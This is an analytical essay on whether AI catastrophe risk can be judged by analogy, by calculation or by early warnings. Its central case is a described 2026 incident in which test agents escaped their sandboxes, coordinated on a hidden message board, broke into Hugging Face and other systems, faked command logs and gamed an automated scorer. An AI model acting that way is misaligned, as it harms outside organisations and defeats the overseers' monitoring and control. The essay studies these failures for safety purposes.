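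People disagree about how useful it is to control the fuel. The blog post *Against Doom and Pause AI* argues that AI has nothing equivalent to uranium or smallpox samples, so physical controls will be less effective than in other dangerous sciences, or at least very different. That is true of a model that people have already downloaded, but less true of the next frontier model, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022.

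The argument that people will master AI as they mastered fire does rather badly on this test. AI is clearly useful, as fire is, which gives people a reason to persist but doesn't make AI controllable. AI only partly shares the features that let people learn from fires, and the agents' tendency to look for ways round restrictions is the kind of essential difference Hesse had in mind. Advocates could strengthen the argument by making AI's failures easier to see and contain.

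The same difference does little to weaken the warning that careless developers may harm other people. Fires spread through whole streets without having goals, and AI agents have now reached organisations that had nothing to do with the company testing them. The comparison passes Bartha's test fairly well when it is used for this warning.

The "playing with fire" comparison offers no support for the claim that AI could cause human extinction. An argument by analogy takes a feature of one thing and attributes it to another, and no fire has ever wiped out humanity. Anyone who uses the comparison to warn of extinction needs a separate argument that the disaster could be that large, such as Bostrom's about an intelligence explosion or Russell's about engineered diseases.

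### What comparisons are good for

Comparisons can still suggest ideas worth testing. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and the power to melt metal. He knew that pointed metal attracted electricity and wondered whether it would also attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve, so he didn't claim to have proved anything and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Three years later French experimenters drew sparks from a tall iron rod during a storm. Someone who compares AI to fire might similarly ask what would serve as a firebreak between one company's agents and everyone else's computers. Engineers can answer that by building one and trying to get past it.

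A single case can also refute a sweeping claim. If an optimist says that people always regain control of dangerous things in the end, the town of Centralia, Pennsylvania, is a counterexample. In 1962 a fire spread from a rubbish tip into the coal seams beneath the town. Several attempts to put it out failed, the government paid almost everyone to leave, and the fire is still burning. The example works even if coal fires don't resemble AI, because the optimist's claim covers all dangerous things. But the optimist can still say that people *usually* regain control, which a single case doesn't refute.

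Barnett and colleagues themselves use a counterexample of this kind. They cite Microsoft to argue against the idea that an AI must be either too weak to resist control or strong enough to destroy humanity. Nobody could easily switch Microsoft off, but it can't take over the world. The example is a fair reply to anyone who says there is no middle ground, though it doesn't show how long AI would stay there.

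Claims about what usually happens require counting cases, but people often present a single favourite comparison as if they had counted. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, lists the things people call taking the "outside view". The phrase ought to mean working out how often similar events have happened in similar situations. Kokotajlo credits Yudkowsky with the observation that people sometimes wrongly apply it to plain reasoning by analogy.

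People most often use comparisons to explain something they have other reasons to believe, as Bengio did with his grizzly bear. Barnett accepts this use, though he worries that it brings in false assumptions. It may be impossible to keep them all out. The reader who argued with Manheim pointed out that even the sentence "AI runs on computer chips" will mislead people in some ways, by making them think of other things that run on chips. Barnett's own description of the future, in which AIs are "born directly into our society" and grow familiar with human ways, sounds a lot like one of children. He had said plainly that it was a picture and not an argument, which is probably as much as anyone can do.

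### "But AI is different"

The critics so far complain that people take comparisons too seriously, but a more recent complaint is that people who fear AI dismiss them too easily. In the pseudonymous essay *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe rests on the single premise that AI differs so much from everything before it that no precedent applies.

AgentMa gives three examples. When someone points out that rulers and slaveholders have controlled unwilling populations for millennia, people who fear AI reply that the people they controlled had human goals and limited power, unlike a superintelligence. When someone says that neither humans nor chimpanzees pursue one goal relentlessly, they reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to. When someone says that AI can't improve itself quickly because chips are scarce, they reply that a cleverer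 system would get round the shortage. In each case they imagine a future system powerful enough to make the precedent irrelevant.

The essay calls this reasoning "self-sealing". Superintelligence doesn't exist, so it belongs to no group of past cases. People can imagine enough intelligence overcoming any obstacle. And because nobody has specified the system in detail, defenders of the reasoning can always add whatever difference from past cases they need. AgentMa also doubts that armchair reasoning can predict something unprecedented when historians still disagree about what ended slavery, despite having full archives.

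This is partly right. A person who answers every objection with "a superintelligence would find a way" is making a claim that no evidence could count against. But the essay is too quick to treat its precedents as reassuring, because history also includes failures of control. Enslaved people in Haiti rose up in 1791, defeated Napoleon's army and founded a state in 1804, although they had no advantage in intelligence over the people who had enslaved them.

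The objection also applies to the other side. In a comment on *But AI is Different*, an AI agent called Luci, which admits to having a stake in the matter, argues that putting an unprecedented system into a familiar category is as hard to justify as taking it out of one. Optimists do say that AI is different when it suits them. Andreessen dismisses comparisons with living things because AI is mathematics and code. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison with evolution because gradient descent works differently, and anyone can reject the tiger cub comparison because developers can inspect and retrain an AI. Some of these replies, like some of the pessimists', are good because they specify which part of the process differs and why that changes the result.

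Hesse's and Bartha's standards can separate the useful versions of "AI is different" from the empty ones. Someone who says that the history of fire safety is a poor guide because AI agents look for ways around barriers has named a condition that learning to control fire depended on, and claimed that AI doesn't meet it. Researchers can test that claim by observing agents behind barriers, and if the agents stopped trying to get out, the speaker would have to reconsider. People who say "a superintelligence would find a way" name no such condition, and neither does Andreessen when he appeals to past panics, so no experiment on present systems could count against either claim.

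Another reader of the essay sensibly suggested that history is a good guide to how fast a new technology spreads through the economy, but not to whether AI will be able to do all mental work, because electricity and television had no means of doing it and AI might. Luci draws the bolder conclusion that caution is the reasonable response if nobody can justify confidence either way and the worst outcome is far worse than a missed opportunity. That argument is respectable, but it depends on a judgement about how bad missing the opportunity would be.

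## Can the danger be calculated in advance?

Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether AI could kill everyone, because no one would survive a positive result. The alternative is to calculate the danger in advance, as physicists did in the 1940s when they asked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the Earth's atmosphere.

The question came up in the summer of 1942, when Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group in Berkeley to think about how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller pointed out that the explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely.

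Oppenheimer still took a train to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, who was on holiday there. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells Compton's later account of their talk beside a lake. Oppenheimer explained that fusion needs very high temperatures, which a fission bomb would produce. He also worried about the hydrogen in seawater.

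Before the first bomb test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945, the physicist Emil Konopinski had convinced his colleagues that the atmosphere would not ignite. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it anyway. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, was displeased but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves. But James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, recalled that when the light filled the sky, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

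### Gains and losses

The best-known version of the calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a classified report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They wrote it in August 1946, more than a year after Trinity, so it cannot have reassured anyone before the test, though the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

The report compares how fast fusion would add energy to the hot gas with how fast the gas would lose it. Nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) per reaction. The gas loses energy as its electrons give off X-rays, most of which escape because air is so transparent to them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". If it was above 1, the gas would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it, and the reaction would die out.

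They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, because nobody had measured it, so they chose to exaggerate the danger wherever they were uncertain. For example, they assumed that nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed, and that every reaction would release the full 17.7 MeV.

Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). That margin is thin, but Wiescher and Langanke estimate that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees. The Trinity device was a sphere about a metre and a half across, while the report estimated that reaching the dangerous range would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a ball of hot air that large, escaping X-rays would pick up extra energy from the electrons, which would cool the gas further.

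In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen fuses. Wiescher and Langanke report that it fuses less readily than the 1946 calculation assumed, and that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurement mattered. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the sea contains, and a 20-million-megaton bomb to start the reaction.

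The 1946 report ends less confidently than it begins. It leaves open a "distant" chance that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

### Three in a million

Many accounts of this episode include a probability. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes at length. Compton told her it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been greater than about three in a million, and that it was slightly lower.

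The 1946 report contains no such figure. A safety factor of 1.6 means that losses exceed gains by 60%, and it cannot be converted into odds. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, finds no basis in the report for deriving a probability in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". In 1976, Bethe had written that igniting the atmosphere "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

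Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected it. If so, Compton considered a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone to be roughly the limit of what the war justified. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average. Accepting it is also hard to reconcile with his remark about the Nazis, which seems to rule out any risk at all.

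### What a good calculation can miss

Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, is the usual warning against trusting such calculations. The bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had left out one of the fuel's nuclear reactions. They counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, which fuses easily. They expected the lithium-7, which made up more than half the lithium, to do almost nothing in the instant before the bomb blew itself apart. But a fast enough neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, with a neutron left over.

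An error of that size would more than wipe out a safety factor of 1.6. But the designers of the 1954 bomb made a best guess, which can easily be wrong in either direction, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller looked for the worst case. The margin was also far wider at any temperature a real bomb could produce. Castle Bravo therefore supports Bostrom's point that careful people can miss something important, but it doesn't show that the physicists of 1945 were merely lucky.

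Wiescher and Langanke point out that "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also left out a reaction, in which a bomb's neutrons turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction had no bearing on ignition, but by the 1960s weapons tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air.

In 2010 the philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues worked out that once a calculated risk is small enough, most of the danger lies in the chance of such a mistake in the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 10,000 that it is seriously flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 100. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the calculated risk.

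### Talking moonshine

Experts can also wrongly decide that there is nothing to calculate. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London from Germany, read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed. By his own account, he was waiting to cross a street soon afterwards when he saw how atoms might be made to produce power. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two more neutrons, those two could release four, and so on.

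Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, since firing protons at atoms used far more energy than it released. But he spoke as though his conclusion also covered methods nobody had yet thought of, even though his own laboratory had discovered the neutron only the year before.

Bethe's claim that ignition was impossible had a better foundation because it rested on how hot air loses energy, which is the same whatever kind of bomb heats it. Someone who says that AI could never threaten humanity needs a similar argument, one that applies to systems nobody has designed yet. Pointing out the weaknesses of current models is closer to Rutherford's reasoning.

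Szilard's foresight was not perfect either. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 but couldn't find an element that would sustain one, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty that it didn't need to keep the patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium splits. Szilard then urged physicists to keep their work on fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study in which Katja Grace found that his efforts to prevent a nuclear catastrophe had limited or ambiguous success.

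Early in 1939 Fermi told his colleague Isidor Rabi that a chain reaction in uranium was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

People retell the story of Rutherford and Szilard because Rutherford was confident and wrong, and they forget most of the times a confident scientist was right. The story is a reason to check a frightening idea, as the physicists at Los Alamos did, but it doesn't make the idea any more likely to be true.

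### The numbers people give for AI

The closest thing to the safety factor in AI is probably how much a system gains from each round of improving itself. Nobody knows how to measure this gain for a future system, or even set a worst case for it. Developers can predict fairly well how accurately a larger model will guess the next word of a text, but they have no tested equation for predicting a system's goals from its training method.

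Researchers estimate the danger anyway, in several ways. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger posted on X his personal judgement that there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, according to The Standard. Rafizadeh considers such warnings significant because they come from people who know the industry, but does not consider them proof. Knowing the industry helps in judging whether a company's safeguards work, but it is less clear that it helps in judging whether a superintelligence would want to kill people, since nobody in the industry has observed one.

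In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. The group asked some of them specifically about a catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. But losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. At least some of these answers seem to reflect the wording of the question more than a considered view of the danger.

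In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the problem into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. For example, he gave a 65% chance that people could build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, and an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to do so. Multiplying the six estimates (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95) gives about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The method lets critics see exactly which step to dispute. The result is also very sensitive to the individual estimates. If each were a fifth higher (and none above 100%), the result would be about 13%, and if each were a fifth lower, it would be a little over 1%.

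In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists debated for months with superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events. At the end, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The debate barely narrowed the gap. Superforecasters' records are good evidence of skill, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. In the same tournament they gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists' forecast of about 9% was better but still poor.

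All these estimates except Hubinger's date from 2023 or earlier. They also cover different periods, either a decade or the rest of the century, and different outcomes, since a permanent loss of power need not kill anyone.

Hussein Abbass, the professor who called such percentages "absolutely unscientific", has a good deal of support. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that there are only a few ways to arrive at a probability. Insurers count past accidents, but there are no past human extinctions to count. Physicists can reason from a well-tested theory, as Bethe did, but there is no such theory of AI. The other way is personal judgement, which people can check by comparing forecasts with what happened, but nobody can do this for forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers.

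That is a strong objection to treating "10 percent" as a measurement, but it applies equally to calling the risk negligible. Numbers still have a modest advantage over words because they show how much people disagree. Hubinger and a superforecaster might both call extinction "unlikely" even though one of them thinks it is more than 25 times as likely as the other does.

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate what he calls the "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build AI smarter than people ends with humans losing control of the Earth. He has put it above 90%. The name refers to an earlier figure, attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton, that was probably never calculated.

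### Arguing that a system is safe

A developer could instead write a safety case, arguing that a particular system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case should show that the system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so a company would have to explain why a system is safe enough to build as well as release. OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 would apply this to some frontier training runs.

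Part of such an argument can closely resemble the one about nitrogen. Suppose a company wants to show that a model can't copy itself out of a data centre. If the model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets no more than 10 gigabytes leave each day, copying them out would take at least 200 days, however clever the model is. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is useful because it doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals. The weakness, as with Castle Bravo, is that somebody may have overlooked something, such as an employee who could carry the weights out on a hard drive.

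Developers find it easiest to argue that a model can't cause a disaster, but this gets harder as models improve. When they can no longer argue this, they have to show that their safeguards would hold even if the model tried to defeat them, or that the model can be trusted, and nobody has a worst-case calculation for trustworthiness.

Even in aviation, where safety cases are more rigorous, some have been poor. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. An official review in 2009 found that it had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for thirty years must be safe anyway. A company that has spent heavily on an AI model has even more reason to assume the model is safe, so someone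 outside the company should check its safety case.

### How low is low enough

Even a perfect calculation wouldn't determine how much risk to accept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what is unacceptable.

Physicists have not always handled such calculations well. Around 1999, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists explained why this was extremely implausible and calculated upper limits on the risk from the fact that cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions, have not destroyed the Moon or the stars. One group's first draft said that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".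 Kent points out that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure, and the group withdrew the remark after he objected. The collider ran from 2000 until early 2026 without producing such a disaster. Kent wants society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and he wants experts with no stake in the experiment to take part.

The philosopher Huw Price has suggested a risk limit for AI of about one in 10 million. Hubinger's estimate is at least a million times higher, and even the superforecasters' is 38,000 times higher. If anyone trusted these estimates, Price's limit would settle the matter despite the experts' disagreement, because all the estimates are far above it.

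Cautious people conclude that developers shouldn't proceed until they can show that the risk is low. In 1946, before the first underwater bomb test, the physicist Percy Bridgman similarly wrote that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Critics answer that an unquantified fear can't justify a halt, because people can imagine almost any new technology causing a catastrophe, and nobody could have proved in advance that electricity was safe. They also point out that a halt would mean losing benefits, such as treatments that AI might have helped to find.

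The missing calculation gives neither side much support, because an unknown risk could be high or low. The physicists at Los Alamos could go ahead with some confidence because they feared one specific reaction and could calculate what it required. AI developers can make similar calculations for some dangers, such as a model copying itself, and it is reasonable to insist that they do so before training the model, not a year afterwards. Nobody yet knows what would go into a calculation for the broader fear that a superintelligence would turn on people. A halt that lasted until someone produced one could last indefinitely, so people who want a halt should say what weaker evidence would satisfy them. But if critics won't act on any estimate made in advance, they can learn when to stop only from accidents.

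## Would small failures give warning in time?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in an essay that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. Many people assumed they could put off working on how to control advanced AI until some event showed that it was close. Yudkowsky replied that no event would show this clearly enough for everyone to agree.

Yudkowsky thinks fire alarms work mainly because everyone hears them and knows that everyone else does too, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. Most people would say that an alarm tells them there is a fire, but smoke coming from under a door is better evidence, and he could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire.

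His evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then piped what looked like smoke through a vent in the wall. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students who didn't know about the experiment sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, though it grew thick enough to make them cough. When a student sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires, only 10% reported it.

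If students in groups of three had each behaved as they would alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is large.

Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking panicky. Latané and Darley thought it more likely that each student took the others' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless. The difference matters for AI because an alarm that makes it respectable to act would help people who are worried but embarrassed, while people who have concluded that there is no danger need better evidence.

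Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs, all of them open to dispute. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. If the leading inventors can be so wrong, people outside the leading project are even less likely to know how close a breakthrough is. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. Most of them had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, but after a silence only two answered. One suggested a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. Yudkowsky concluded that most confident predictions of distant dates were not based on a model of progress.

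### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, replied that even fires don't have fire alarms of this kind. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks alarms get people out because they wake those who are asleep, because the noise is unbearable, and because people in places such as schools know that somebody in authority will be annoyed if they stay.

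She also argues that people often act on a danger before it is obvious. Usually one person says that something smells odd, another agrees, and a third goes to look. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that chemicals in spray cans were damaging the ozone layer, and the United States banned most such cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In 1975 biologists who were worried about combining DNA from different organisms met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on precautions, although the experiments hadn't made anyone ill.

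These examples show that people can act without an unmistakable sign, but they are weaker evidence that people will act fast enough. The ozone layer thinned over decades, and a spray-can maker could switch to another propellant without giving up its business. Grace herself says it isn't obvious that the usual process of gathering evidence and arguing about it is enough to deal with the danger from AI.

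Events since then have partly supported both of them. Chief executives and senators now talk openly about human extinction, so embarrassment is a much weaker barrier than it was in 2017. But experts still disagree about whether the signs mean anything, as Yudkowsky predicted, and companies have meanwhile kept building more capable systems.

Grace's most useful point may be that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance how much smoke is too much and what everyone should do when the alarm rings. Writing a cautious rule ahead of time is easier than being the first to react in a smoky room. An AI company can similarly decide beforehand what would make it stop a test or a training run. In 2026 OpenAI experienced the consequences of not having such a rule, or at least not having one that its staff applied everywhere.

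### The July break-in

In the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, so that it could choose safeguards before releasing them. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. It had to retrieve a hidden string of text by exploiting one particular flaw in a program, and was told that other methods would not count.

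According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems, some of which were impossible, and these 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but those that were stuck had found a way to leave messages on an internal server meant for supplying software.

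OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents divided up the work, and some gave orders to others. A few refused to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the activity was clearly unethical. Another noted that it shouldn't harm systems outside its task, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO".

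According to Wijk and colleagues, most of the attacking agents seem to have been looking for ways to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any problem, but they had read a paper about the test and assumed that a scorer would check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues found that early accounts, which said the agents had been looking for answers, were mostly wrong. In late July, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

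They were mistaken. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a main cause of the incident, and some agents were indeed looking for them. Either way, none of the agents seems to have set out to harm Hugging Face. That is reassuring about their goals, but people whose systems an agent breaks into suffer much the same damage whatever it was trying to achieve.

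The damage was real but limited. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and collected passwords and keys to other systems. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. They then gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products. Nobody reported any injuries.

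During the same test, OpenAI's agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. In an earlier training exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a hidden route to the original, copied it and received a high reward. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. In all of these cases, nobody had told the model to attack anyone outside the test.

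### The signs that came first

By July OpenAI had had several smaller warnings. On 12 May an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet when it wasn't supposed to. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. In late June agents gained administrator rights on the software server, and on 4 July they overloaded it until it stopped working. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the agents' message board, and the company resumed its tests. The managers handling the outage didn't know about the board, and the agents set up another on 8 July.

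Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company agrees that some should have prompted an earlier response. Its own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in.

This is a bad sign for anyone who expects small failures to give warning in time. Each one was visible to somebody, but it looked like a technical nuisance, and the people who could have recognised the pattern didn't have all the information. London Underground made a similar mistake with its wooden escalators, which caught fire so often that staff called the fires "smoulderings". Because nobody had died in one, managers underestimated the danger until November 1987, when a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people. After surviving small failures, people can wrongly assume that they will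 survive a larger one.

### What the companies stopped, and for how long

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack and delayed some training. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment work during the pause and said the delays were costly. It announced Astra in September.

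After another security failure later that month, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. It was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in November, and by early December Anthropic had delayed its next frontier model too. The companies chose these pauses themselves. Only two of OpenAI's pauses have a known end, and neither lasted more than a few weeks.

The more lasting change may be in how OpenAI responds to trouble. It already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running it on the July test. It now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that can use software tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is close to what Grace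 had in mind, because under such a rule nobody needs the courage to call a halt on their own.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and the term fits because the attack was harmful but survivable and showed that a larger failure was possible. It also changed what the company did. Another serious failure followed within about two months, which suggests that the first repairs were incomplete. But OpenAI went looking for unauthorised activity after July and was likely to find more of it as a result, so the later discoveries aren't all evidence that it had learned nothing.

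The next warning might not be as easy to notice. Agents developed ways to make the record show one command while they ran another, and at least 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained such fakes. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer. If agents put as much effort into fooling the security team, there might be no server crash to give warning.

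The outside researchers also had to rely on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the enormous record. They say that it made errors and tended to accept the attackers' point of view. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, although they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without their disclosing it. They didn't examine the company's safeguards or its repairs. A warning is much more useful when people know what caused it, and The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's planned repairs would work.

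### Whether it was only a badly configured test

A calmer reading of the July breach is that OpenAI made ordinary mistakes that it knows how to correct. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security advisers at IANS emphasised missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance. On this view, the company gave its agents impossible problems, connected their sandboxes to a vulnerable server and left its best safeguards switched off.

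OpenAI's own figures support this reading quite strongly. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack the systems around it fell by a factor of more than 100. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, existing tools could have prevented the attack without a breakthrough in alignment.

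However, OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack, so the monitoring would catch that attack more easily than a new one. A hundredfold reduction may also be too little when a company runs huge numbers of agents. If, to use invented numbers, safeguards cut the share of agents that would attack the surrounding systems from one in 50 to one in 5,000, about ten out of 50,000 would still do it. In July, a single agent started the main message board, and hundreds followed.

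A configuration error also doesn't explain why the agents behaved as they did once they had the opportunity. OpenAI found that complicated cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026) reported the company's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better security would have contained these agents, but it would not have stopped them from looking for a way out.

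The July attack was probably preventable, as the calmer reading holds. OpenAI had a good monitor but didn't switch it on. This is less comforting than if the company had lacked the tool, because a missing tool can be invented once and kept, while someone has to configure every new test correctly. A mistake will matter more as the models become more capable.

### Could safety measures make the last failure worse?

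In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne ask whether it could be a mistake for companies to prevent as many small failures as they can, as most people would conclude they should. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she'll climb higher before she falls, and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be kinder to refuse.

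They apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises. The first is that a safety failure is certain at some point. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result. The third is that safety measures raise the level of power AI can be expected to reach before that first failure. The fourth is that people shouldn't do things they expect to make matters worse. If all four are true, people shouldn't provide the safety measures.

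In this argument, a "failure" is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so nothing that happened in 2026 counts. The argument is also presented partly as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but most people will find the conclusion hard to believe. A critic has to say which premise is false.

The first and most obvious possibility is that developers might improve safety faster than AI becomes dangerous, and so avoid a major failure. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because safety measures depend on fallible people and because preventing every disaster requires much more reliability than causing one. The July incident supports the point about people, since a team had noticed the problem in May but the managers who needed to know about it in July did not know about it. Even so, an unreliable organisation can still avoid disaster, especially if it also stops making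 its systems more powerful.

The third premise is truer than it may seem. OpenAI made its new controls a condition of resuming frontier research, so they help the climber go higher. She gets no higher during a pause, so the argument counts against safeguards that companies use as permission to continue, but not against stopping. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one policy that could follow from their conclusion.

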